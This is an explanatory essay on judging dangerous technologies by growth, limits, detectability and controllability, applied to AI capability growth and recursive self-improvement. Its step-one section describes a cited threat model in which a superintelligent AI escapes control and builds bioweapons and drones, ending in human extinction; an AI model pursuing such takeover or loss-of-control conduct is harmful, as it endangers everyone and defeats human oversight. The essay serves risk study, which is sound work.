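# Judging a dangerous technology by its properties: growth, resource limits, detectability and control, applied to AI

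## Describing a dangerous technology by its properties

Risk analysts often express the danger of a technology as the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by the harm if it does. Some analysts instead describe the technology by its properties: how the hazard grows, what it needs to grow, how far it can spread, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether anyone could stop it. This approach is most useful for technologies with little or no accident record, such as artificial intelligence, because people can sometimes measure these properties before the first disaster.

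Two hazards can have the same expected deaths but call for almost entirely different precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a depot of explosives has a 1-in-100 chance of detonating in any year, and the blast would kill 500 people in the surrounding streets. A laboratory holds a contagious virus with a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping in any year, and the outbreak would kill 500,000. The expected toll is five deaths a year in each case. Moving the depot five kilometres out of town would remove most of the danger, but moving the laboratory the same distance would not stop an infected technician from carrying the virus home. Splitting the explosives between two well-separated bunkers would roughly halve the worst case, while splitting the virus between two buildings would leave the worst case unchanged and add a second place for it to escape from.

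### The five properties

A property profile is a description of a hazard by separate values for growth, resources, spatial reach, detectability and controllability.

Growth is how the hazard increases once it has started, and the growth regime is the mathematical form of that increase. In linear growth, the hazard increases by the same amount every day. In polynomial growth, it increases as a power of time. For example, when a fire spreads outward in a circle at constant speed, the burnt area increases with the square of the time elapsed. In exponential growth, the hazard multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, so it has a fixed doubling time. Some processes grow faster than exponentially for a while, and any process that meets a limit eventually levels off. The depot has hardly any growth on a timescale that matters to the people nearby, because the explosion is over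 before they can react.

Resources are whatever the growth uses up or depends on, such as fuel, fissile material, people without immunity, computer chips or electricity. Spatial reach is how far the harm can travel from where it began, and by what route. A blast wave weakens with distance, while a virus carried by its hosts does not. Resources and reach both limit a hazard. The binding limit is the one the hazard meets first, which determines its final size or its speed.

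Detectability is whether the hazard gives a recognisable signal early enough for someone to act on it. How early is enough depends on how fast the hazard grows. A test that finds an outbreak after a month may be good enough for a disease that adds ten cases a week but nearly useless for one whose cases double every three days.

Controllability is whether the available interventions can halt the growth, given their actual delays and capacity. A vaccine design is of little use if the factory needs a year to produce the vaccine. The response delay, which is the time from the first possible signal until an intervention takes effect, is often the most informative single number for judging controllability.

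### What the product of probability and harm leaves out

The 500,000 deaths in the virus example depend both on the virus and on what people do after it escapes. Suppose cases double every three days from a single infection. There are about a thousand cases by day 30 and about eight thousand by day 39, so a health service that acts nine days later faces a problem eight times the size. The harm figure therefore depends on an assumed response delay, and anyone who reads only the product cannot tell which delay the analyst assumed or how many deaths a shorter one would prevent. Response speed hardly matters for the depot, since nobody can shorten an explosion by responding quickly.

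An analyst could avoid this loss by writing down a full distribution of outcomes for every possible response, which would reflect the growth rate, the limits and the delays. The information is lost when someone reduces that distribution to a single number and reports only that number.

A second difficulty is how to arrive at the 1-in-100,000 figure. Analysts can count accidents for cars or chemical plants, but for a technology that has never failed in the relevant way, they have to estimate the probability by judgement, and that estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing. A profile does not remove this uncertainty, but it keeps the guess about whether the dangerous process will start separate from whatever people can measure about how it behaves afterwards.

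However, the profile seriously lacks an estimate of how likely the hazard is to start. An insurer cannot set a premium from a doubling time alone. A process that would grow very fast but has no plausible way of starting deserves less money than a slow one that starts every week. Anyone dividing a budget between hazards therefore needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood as well as the profile.

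A model that counts only deaths can also miss most of an accident's consequences. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, discusses a common proposal for comparing one large accident with many small ones, in which the social cost of an accident that kills N people is N raised to some power α. If α is above 1, a single large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 1.5, for instance, one accident with 100 deaths has a social cost of 1,000 units, while a hundred accidents with one death each have a combined social cost of 100. The paper then discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths and which experts expected to cause few if any later cancers. The formula gives this accident a social cost near zero whatever α is, but it changed the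 structure and prospects of the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people had taken the accident as a sign of trouble to come. This is evidence about social consequences, and it does not show that death counts understate the physical danger of reactors.

### Where the method comes from

The closest precedent for the property profile is *The nature of technological hazard* (Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic, 1983), a paper in *Science* that described 93 technological hazards using quantitative physical, biological and social measures. It gave each hazard a profile of its "hazardousness", a term chosen to distinguish the concept from the narrower conventional idea of risk. It also proposed using these profiles to decide systematically which hazards to manage first.

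The descriptors overlapped enough to reduce to five underlying features, each corresponding to a different kind of extreme hazard. Pesticides are extreme because they are designed to kill living things. Asbestos stays dangerous for a long time, and its harm appears long after exposure. Jumbo jets can kill hundreds of people at once, while motor vehicles do steady harm almost everywhere. The last kind is a diffuse global threat, such as carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. These five features only partly match the five properties in the profile above. Spatial extent and delay have clear counterparts among the features, but growth does not, which is understandable because hazards such as cars and asbestos don't reproduce.

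Hohenemser and colleagues then tested the profile on lay people in pilot experiments. The participants understood it, and the paper reports that it appeared to capture a large fraction of their concern about hazards. This result is preliminary, but it bears on an old dispute over whether lay people's concerns about risk simply reflect ignorance. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' judgments of risk closely follow technical estimates of yearly deaths. Lay people can also estimate yearly deaths fairly well, but when asked about "risk" they consider other factors too, such as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. If a profile built from measured quantities captures much of that concern, then at least some of it is a response to real features of the hazard and shouldn't be attributed to ignorance.

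Slovic had come to the 1983 paper from a different line of work, which measured how people perceive a technology's properties. That work began as a disagreement with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer acceptable risk from historical data. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, and concluded that, for the same benefit, the public tolerates about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary ones such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted the assumption and asked people directly. In their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether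 people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm comes, how well the exposed people know the risk, how well scientists know it, how far personal skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The nine ratings tended to rise and fall together in two groups, which researchers now call dread risk (catastrophic, fatal, frightening) and unknown risk (new, delayed, poorly understood).

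Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. They recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept 75 after attention checks. The ranking of the items by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Two factors again explained most of the variance in the nine ratings, 84 per cent in total. The unknown factor's share fell from 59 per cent in 1978 to 47 per cent, while dread's rose from 21 to 37 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for a proper statistical comparison of the factors, and that the two groups of people were not alike, so the shift is suggestive at best and less certain than the stable ranking.

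The 2016 data are most useful for assessing a technology as evidence that perceived properties can drift far from actual ones. Nuclear power was an outlier on the unknown factor in 1978 but ranked only tenth of 30 in the later study, though the physics of fission had not changed. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, vaccinations became safer and more effective over those decades, yet people rated them as more dreaded and less known than before.

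The two senses differ most clearly for "control." The psychometric scale measures whether an exposed person can avoid death by skill or diligence. On that scale, where 7 is fully controllable, handguns scored 4.92 and commercial aviation 2.68, the second-lowest value of all 30 items after nuclear power. Aviation's low score is sensible because a passenger can do little to avoid dying in a crash. In a property profile, controllability means how well institutions can control the technology. Aviation is under rather good control in that sense, because accidents and deaths have fallen steadily since the 1970s while passenger numbers grew.

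Researchers went on adding characteristics. A National Academies appendix, *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk*, compiles 40 of them from the 1983 paper and six other sources, and it does separate institutional from personal controllability. It also includes the ability to contain adverse effects, the speed with which adverse events occur, and the spatial distribution of risks. None of the 40 is about whether the hazard makes more of itself or what it would need to keep going.

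Those two missing properties are the core of Bill Joy's argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. First, engineered organisms and self-replicating machines can multiply, while a bomb goes off only once. Second, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large protected facilities. He expected the newer technologies to need neither, so knowledge alone might let small groups cause mass destruction. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research altogether.

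A technology can meet one of Joy's two grounds without meeting the other. Copying affects growth, while the need for rare materials limits resources and so makes control easier. Governments can inspect enriched uranium, for example, because it is hard to make and can be counted. Joy also gave no rates, and knowing that a technology copies itself is of very little use without knowing how fast it does so and from what materials.

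AI partly fits Joy's description. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model (an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters), and the file can be copied without limit. But training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips, and running many copies also takes many chips. In the materials it requires, AI therefore falls somewhere between Joy's two groups, and its position depends on whether one is considering the training, the file or the running copies.

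Later schemes also used separate criteria but chose different ones. *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), by Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, judges a risk by criteria that include its extent of damage, its probability, the uncertainty about both, its geographic spread, its persistence, its reversibility and the delay before harm appears. It sorts risks into six classes named after figures from Greek myth. Damocles, for example, stands for large damage at low probability, as with a nuclear plant, and Cassandra for harm that is likely and large but so delayed that people dismiss it. The classes are meant to match each risk with a way of handling it, which a ranking by expected deaths cannot do.

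Jonathan Tucker's edited volume *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) covers technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses. It assesses the risk of misuse (how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm it could do and how soon) separately from what Tucker calls governability. Technology embodied in hardware, for instance, is easier to regulate than know-how. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), is even closer to the profile. It sorts catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it.

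Frameworks made for AI mostly classify risks in other ways. The review behind *The AI risk repository* found two types. Causal frameworks set out how, when or why a risk might arise, and domain frameworks list specific harms. Both are useful for checking that no risk has been overlooked. Neither, by itself, gives a rate of growth or a response delay, and two risks in the same category can differ greatly on both.

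### The procedure

An assessment by properties goes through six steps, and the order matters, because most of the later answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Fix what is being assessed. "AI" is too broad to have a growth rate. The number of running copies of one model, the ability of the best available model and the industry's total computing power all grow, at different speeds and for different reasons. "The virus" is too broad as well, if one strain spreads through the air and another does not.
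2. Find the growth regime, and the speed that goes with it. Where growth is exponential, this means a doubling time, with a range around it and a note of how long anyone has observed it.
3. Find the limits. Work out what the growth consumes, how much of that there is, how far the hazard can travel, and which of these stops it first. With a doubling time in hand, the analyst can also say roughly when that would be.
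4. Ask whether it can be seen. Name the signal, say who is watching for it, and estimate how large the hazard will be when they notice.
5. Ask whether it can be stopped. Name the intervention, add up the response delay, and let the hazard go on growing for that long. If it is by then bigger than the intervention can handle, the answer is no, however good the intervention looked at the start.
6. Compare the profile with those of hazards that people already know how to manage, one property at a time. Adding the values up into a single score would throw away the separation that the previous five steps were for. A match on one property is a reason to borrow the precautions that depend on that property, and no reason to borrow the rest.

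## Step one: what grows, and how fast

The assessor has to name the quantity that is growing before looking for its growth rate. Epidemiologists rarely have to think about this, because nearly all of them count cases. For AI, there are at least four candidates. The first is capability, or how difficult a task the best available system can do. The second is the pace of AI research, or how quickly capability improves, which may rise as AI systems take over more of the research. The third is the number of copies of a system running at once, and the fourth is the number of people who hold a copy of a model and can do what they like with it.

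These quantities can change independently. If a company publishes the parameters of a two-year-old model, the number of people who hold it may rise from a few hundred to a million within weeks, but the best system in the world is no better than before. If the company instead trains a far better model and keeps it on its own servers, capability jumps while the number of holders hardly changes. Nobody can check the claim that "AI is growing exponentially" without knowing which quantity it refers to.

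The harm in question usually determines which quantity to track. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to specify that harm. It describes six much-discussed risks along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI does damage by succeeding or by failing, whether a human or an AI is acting, whether one agent takes part or many, whether the causes run in a simple chain or interact, whether the harm falls on outsiders, and whether it is direct or a knock-on effect. It then identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk.

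In what Chin calls sudden loss of control, a single AI acts competently and does direct harm, with or without intent. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes the scenario from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic, but it is enough to identify what to measure. Since it begins with AI systems rapidly improving themselves, the relevant quantity is capability, along with the pace of research that drives it. In gradual loss of control, many agents take part, nobody intends the result, and AI displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy. Somebody worried about that should measure the share of work that AI does, and a fast-rising test score could mislead them badly.

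The profile has no entry for speed, so it can't replace step one. A growth analyst might also misread two of its terms. "Linear" describes the causal path, so Chin can label sudden loss of control linear even though it starts with a feedback loop. "Reach" separates the people taking part in an activity from third parties and doesn't measure distance. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and doesn't estimate probabilities or severities.

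### Growth regimes

Having named the quantity, the assessor asks how the amount already present affects the speed at which more appears. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a formula common in economics that covers most of the possible answers. With p for the power, it is

dA/dt = c × A^p

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows and c is a constant. When p is 0, the existing amount doesn't affect the rate, so growth is linear, as when a tap fills a bath. When p is ½, A grows with the square of time. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is above 1, it is faster than exponential.

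Fire-safety engineers' standard design curve assumes that a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of time. The formula is Q = αt², where Q is the heat output, t is the time since the fire took hold and α depends on what is burning. A "fast" fire reaches about 1 megawatt (1,055 kilowatts) after 150 seconds, which makes α about 0.047 kilowatts per second squared. After five minutes it gives off a little over 4 megawatts. Each doubling takes longer than the last. After the 1-megawatt mark, the first takes 62 seconds, the next 88 and the one after that 124. If the fire instead doubled every minute from that mark on, it would give off about 190 megawatts ten minutes after it took hold, compared with 17 megawatts on the t-squared curve.

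A fire behaves roughly like this because it spreads at its edge, where flame meets fresh fuel. The perimeter of a patch is proportional to the square root of its area, so p = ½. Mould whose edge advances a centimetre a day covers about 314 square centimetres after ten days and 1,257 after twenty. In a solid lump that grows at its surface, the surface area is proportional to the ⅔ power of the volume, so the volume grows with the cube of time. When something copies itself, each copy may be able to make another in an hour, but the copies in the middle of a crowded patch have no fresh material, so growth is exponential only while the patch is small or the copies can travel.

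Fission in a bomb is exponential because neutrons fly through the metal and can hit an unsplit nucleus almost anywhere in it. The multiplication factor k is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei, and with k = 2 a chain that starts from a single fission splits all of them in about 80 generations. A generation takes roughly 10 nanoseconds, so the chain lasts less than a microsecond, and the last ten generations release 99.9 per cent of the energy. A real bomb has a lower k and blows itself apart before it has used all its fuel. Lowering k to 1.1 would stretch the chain to about 565 generations, which is still only six microseconds.

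The reproduction number R0 is the same kind of number as k, with new infections per case in place of new fissions per fission. Neither contains any unit of time, so neither gives a speed until someone adds the length of a generation. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give the doubling time of a growing outbreak as roughly

ln 2 × Tg / (R0 − 1)

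where ln 2 is about 0.69 and Tg, the generation time, is the mean interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Over one generation each case adds R0 new ones and drops out itself, which leaves a net gain of R0 − 1. For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues take a mean of about three days. If R0 is 2, cases then double in about 2.1 days, and if R0 is 1.5, in about 4.2. The formula is approximate because the spread of infections around the mean matters too. If everybody passed the virus on exactly three days after catching it, an R0 of 2 would double the cases every three days.

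Influenza cases with an R0 of 2 and uranium fissions with a k of 2 both double each generation, but the fission generations pass about 26 trillion times as fast.

In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the quantity would pass every finite value before two years were up. Ord mentions a historical case from the economist Michael Kremer, in which the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, until growth began to slow in the twentieth century. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord treats the date at which the formula goes to infinity as a sign that some other process has to take over before then.

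Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt equals A × log A, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. In practice, the generation time is what matters. If every round of improvement takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any fixed date, so the process can't reach infinity by then, however large the improvement in each round. To do so, it would need rounds that keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

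An assessor can test whether growth is exponential by writing down successive doubling times. If they lengthen, growth is slower than exponential, and if they shorten, it is faster. The test needs a fair number of doublings, because with only two or three, noise can hide the difference, and a process that will soon level off still looks exponential at the start.

### The threshold between dying out and growing

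It makes sense to check whether a self-propagating process grows at all before working out how fast. If k or R0 is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before. A single fission then leads on average to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, counting itself, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. At 1.01 there is no such limit, and the chain can go on until it runs out of fuel or something disperses it. Raising k from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore makes a runaway reaction possible, whereas raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 only speeds one up. Reactor operators hold k almost exactly at 1, which they can do partly because a small share of the neutrons emerges late.

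Just above the threshold, growth is slow. With a three-day generation time, cases double about every three weeks at an R0 of 1.1 and about every six weeks at an R0 of 1.05. A slow start is therefore poor evidence that a process is below the threshold.

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the reaction spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe found this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at a given temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, so a heated region would cool and the reaction would die out.

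This meant they didn't need to know how fast a fire in the atmosphere would spread or how anyone might put it out. But the answer depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured well. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged the weak experimental basis and recommended further work. A threshold calculation for AI has the same problem, with much worse data.

### How fast AI capability has grown

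Capability has no natural unit, so its growth rate depends on how people choose to measure it. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by the time a skilled person needs for a task.

METR tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 per cent.

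A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish much sooner. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every such task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

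For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits the horizons far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve is so close to an exponential that small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The comparison with a hyperbola includes no models released after March 2025, so it can't show whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

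Estimates of the doubling time disagree by more than a factor of two. METR's original figure was about seven months. METR (January 2026), in "Time Horizon 1.1", used a larger set of tasks and found 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?", and Anthropic (June 2026), in "When AI builds itself", both arrived at about four months, though the institute was looking at the 80 per cent horizon. The differences add up quickly:

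| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 13 to 14 months |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2 years |

Much of the disagreement is about which years to include. A trend since 2019 includes the slower early years, while a trend since 2024 rests on fewer models and may reflect an unusually fast period. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the pace will probably drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. In "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results", METR (March 2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That is only about a third of a doubling, so it does not explain the gap.

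Measuring the longest horizons is a separate problem. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the 50 per cent point, METR needs long tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent completes nearly all of them, the point lies beyond most of the data, and a couple of lucky runs or one faulty task could move the estimate by hours. If several new models all scored "at least 16 hours", that would therefore not be evidence of a slowdown.

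Another measure is also close to its limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, covers tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so well on them that its time horizon is hard to estimate. It is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, whose limitations the researchers acknowledge. But a model passing a 2028 forecast within months is a good reason to put a wide range around any extrapolated doubling time.

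Whether growth is linear or exponential depends partly on the measure used. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its data insight on the index's frontier (Epoch AI, September 2026) finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is linear growth. METR's horizons grew exponentially over much the same period. Both can be true, just as an earthquake's energy rises by a factor of about 32 when its magnitude rises by one. "Exponential" here describes capability measured in hours of human work, so an assessor should record the unit with the rate. A fair entry in the profile would be a doubling time of about four months, with a range from three to seven, for software tasks of up to 16 hours.

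### Whether AI research can feed itself

Human researchers with ever more hardware produced most of the growth so far. If AI systems do the research instead, the speed of improvement may come to depend on the level already reached, as in an epidemic. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

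The argument concerns software efficiency, which is higher when reaching a given capability takes less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

If AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency may take more research than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. With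 r = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and on paper efficiency becomes infinite in just under five years. With r = 0.8, they take 14, 17 and 20 months, and progress gradually slows.

The threshold is r = 1, and the evidence doesn't firmly establish whether r is above or below it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation. They stress that the data are limited and the model is stylised. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues,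 who found that the returns may be high enough for this kind of acceleration but that the evidence is not conclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, and assume that efficiency and inputs both triple every year. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency figure. The estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model, which would give an r of about 0.4 or about 2.1. The plausible inputs therefore allow both a process that fizzles out and one that runs away, unlike in the atmosphere calculation, where losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

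The main objection to the argument is that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips will mostly be waiting for computing time. Chan and colleagues accept that in that case the limited data are evidence against a purely software-driven explosion. They also offer the counterargument that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and may get better at it. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

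The objection gets some support from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some software advances help only at large scale, part of the past progress depended on growing hardware and would stop if the hardware stopped growing. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of building a model. If there are two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve just one of them, then even reducing that stage's computing power to zero would only double overall efficiency.

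That debate is mostly about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double total research effort, which means roughly 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed for the loop to sustain itself.

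The 9 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, each of those was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. They also conclude that the threshold has not yet been reached but is probably getting closer.

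A feedback loop in research could also speed up some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. An assessor tracking the pace of algorithm research might then correctly find runaway growth, while another tracking AI's share of economic work found very little.

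Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the threshold in terms that an epidemiologist would recognise. The reproduction number for AI research is

R_AI = χ × a / σ

where a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they shrink. Take invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.5 for χ and 0.2 for σ, which give 0.75. If the company improves its testing and review so that χ rises to 0.8, R_AI becomes 1.2. The loop has crossed the threshold although the model is no more capable than it was.

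More researchers and more chips speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model without changing R_AI, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the loop is above the threshold. Growth just above the threshold can be slow and easy to miss, as in an epidemic with an R0 of 1.05. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If R_AI is 1.5 and a full cycle takes six months, gains can double about every ten months at best, however much research effort goes in. These results describe a model, and Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts.

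In the same model, the result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary around the thing that grows. Suppose that in each of two companies, a gain leads to 0.7 units of further gain at the same company and 0.4 at the other, because people change jobs, read each other's papers and use each other's tools. Each company alone is below the threshold at 0.7, but together they are above it at 1.1, so an assessor who examined them separately would pass both.

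## Step two: what the growth runs out of, and how far it can spread

The second step is to work out what a hazard will run out of, and when, because its growth rate holds only while its supplies last. If influenza kept spreading at an R0 of 2, with each case infecting two more people, it would go from one case to eight billion in about ten weeks. Real outbreaks stop short of that because they run out of people to infect.

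After listing the inputs and finding the binding limit, the assessor has to ask how much harm the hazard will have done by the time it reaches that limit. This step is easy to forget. Every hazard has a limit somewhere, but it may come too late to prevent serious harm, as when a fire runs out of fuel only after burning down a city.

Growth can be limited in total by a fixed stock, such as the furniture in a burning room, or in speed by the rate at which an input arrives, such as the air coming through the door. Robert Freitas's analysis of self-replicating nanomachines considers both limits, because such machines would need a stock of material and a supply of energy.

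A rough estimate of a limit is often good enough. If growth is exponential and the true limit is ten times higher than the assessor thought, the hazard reaches it only 3.3 doubling times later than expected, which is a week for the influenza outbreak. With the same error, the t-squared fire in step one would take more than three times as long as expected to reach its limit, so that limit needs a more careful estimate.

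### Fire, fission and infection

A fire in a room can grow only until it uses all the air coming in, and how long it lasts depends on the fuel. Fire engineers estimate the largest fire that an opening can supply with air as about 1,500 × A × √H kilowatts, where A is the area of the opening in square metres and H is its height in metres. For a bedroom with one open door, 2 metres high and 80 centimetres wide, that is 3.4 megawatts. The "fast" fire from step one would reach this limit after about four and a half minutes and then stop growing. If the room holds the equivalent of 400 kilograms of wood, the fire can burn at that rate for a little over half an hour.

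Neither limit protects anyone in the room, because a room like this usually flashes over, meaning that nearly everything in it catches fire at once, at between 1 and 1.5 megawatts, and this fire reaches that level within three minutes. The heat can also raise the air limit by breaking a window. An opening 1.5 metres wide and 1 metre high lets in enough air for another 2.25 megawatts.

Outdoors there is plenty of air, so fuel and distance matter more. A firebreak is a strip without fuel that is too wide for flames to cross. But a strong wind can carry burning embers a kilometre or more, so a break that stops a grass fire on a calm day may fail in a storm.

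Different things limit the size of a nuclear explosion and the number of bombs. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split before the bomb blew itself apart. A larger world supply of uranium would not have made that explosion bigger. The supply of highly enriched uranium or plutonium does limit the number of bombs. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it takes large plants. The Manhattan Project spent well over four-fifths of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which mostly produced these materials, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

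A bomb's blast has a fairly short reach. The distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield, because the energy spreads through a volume. If a 15-kiloton bomb wrecks most houses within 1.7 kilometres, a 1-megaton bomb, with 67 times the energy, wrecks them within about 7 kilometres. Splitting that megaton into ten 100-kiloton bombs would wreck about twice the area.

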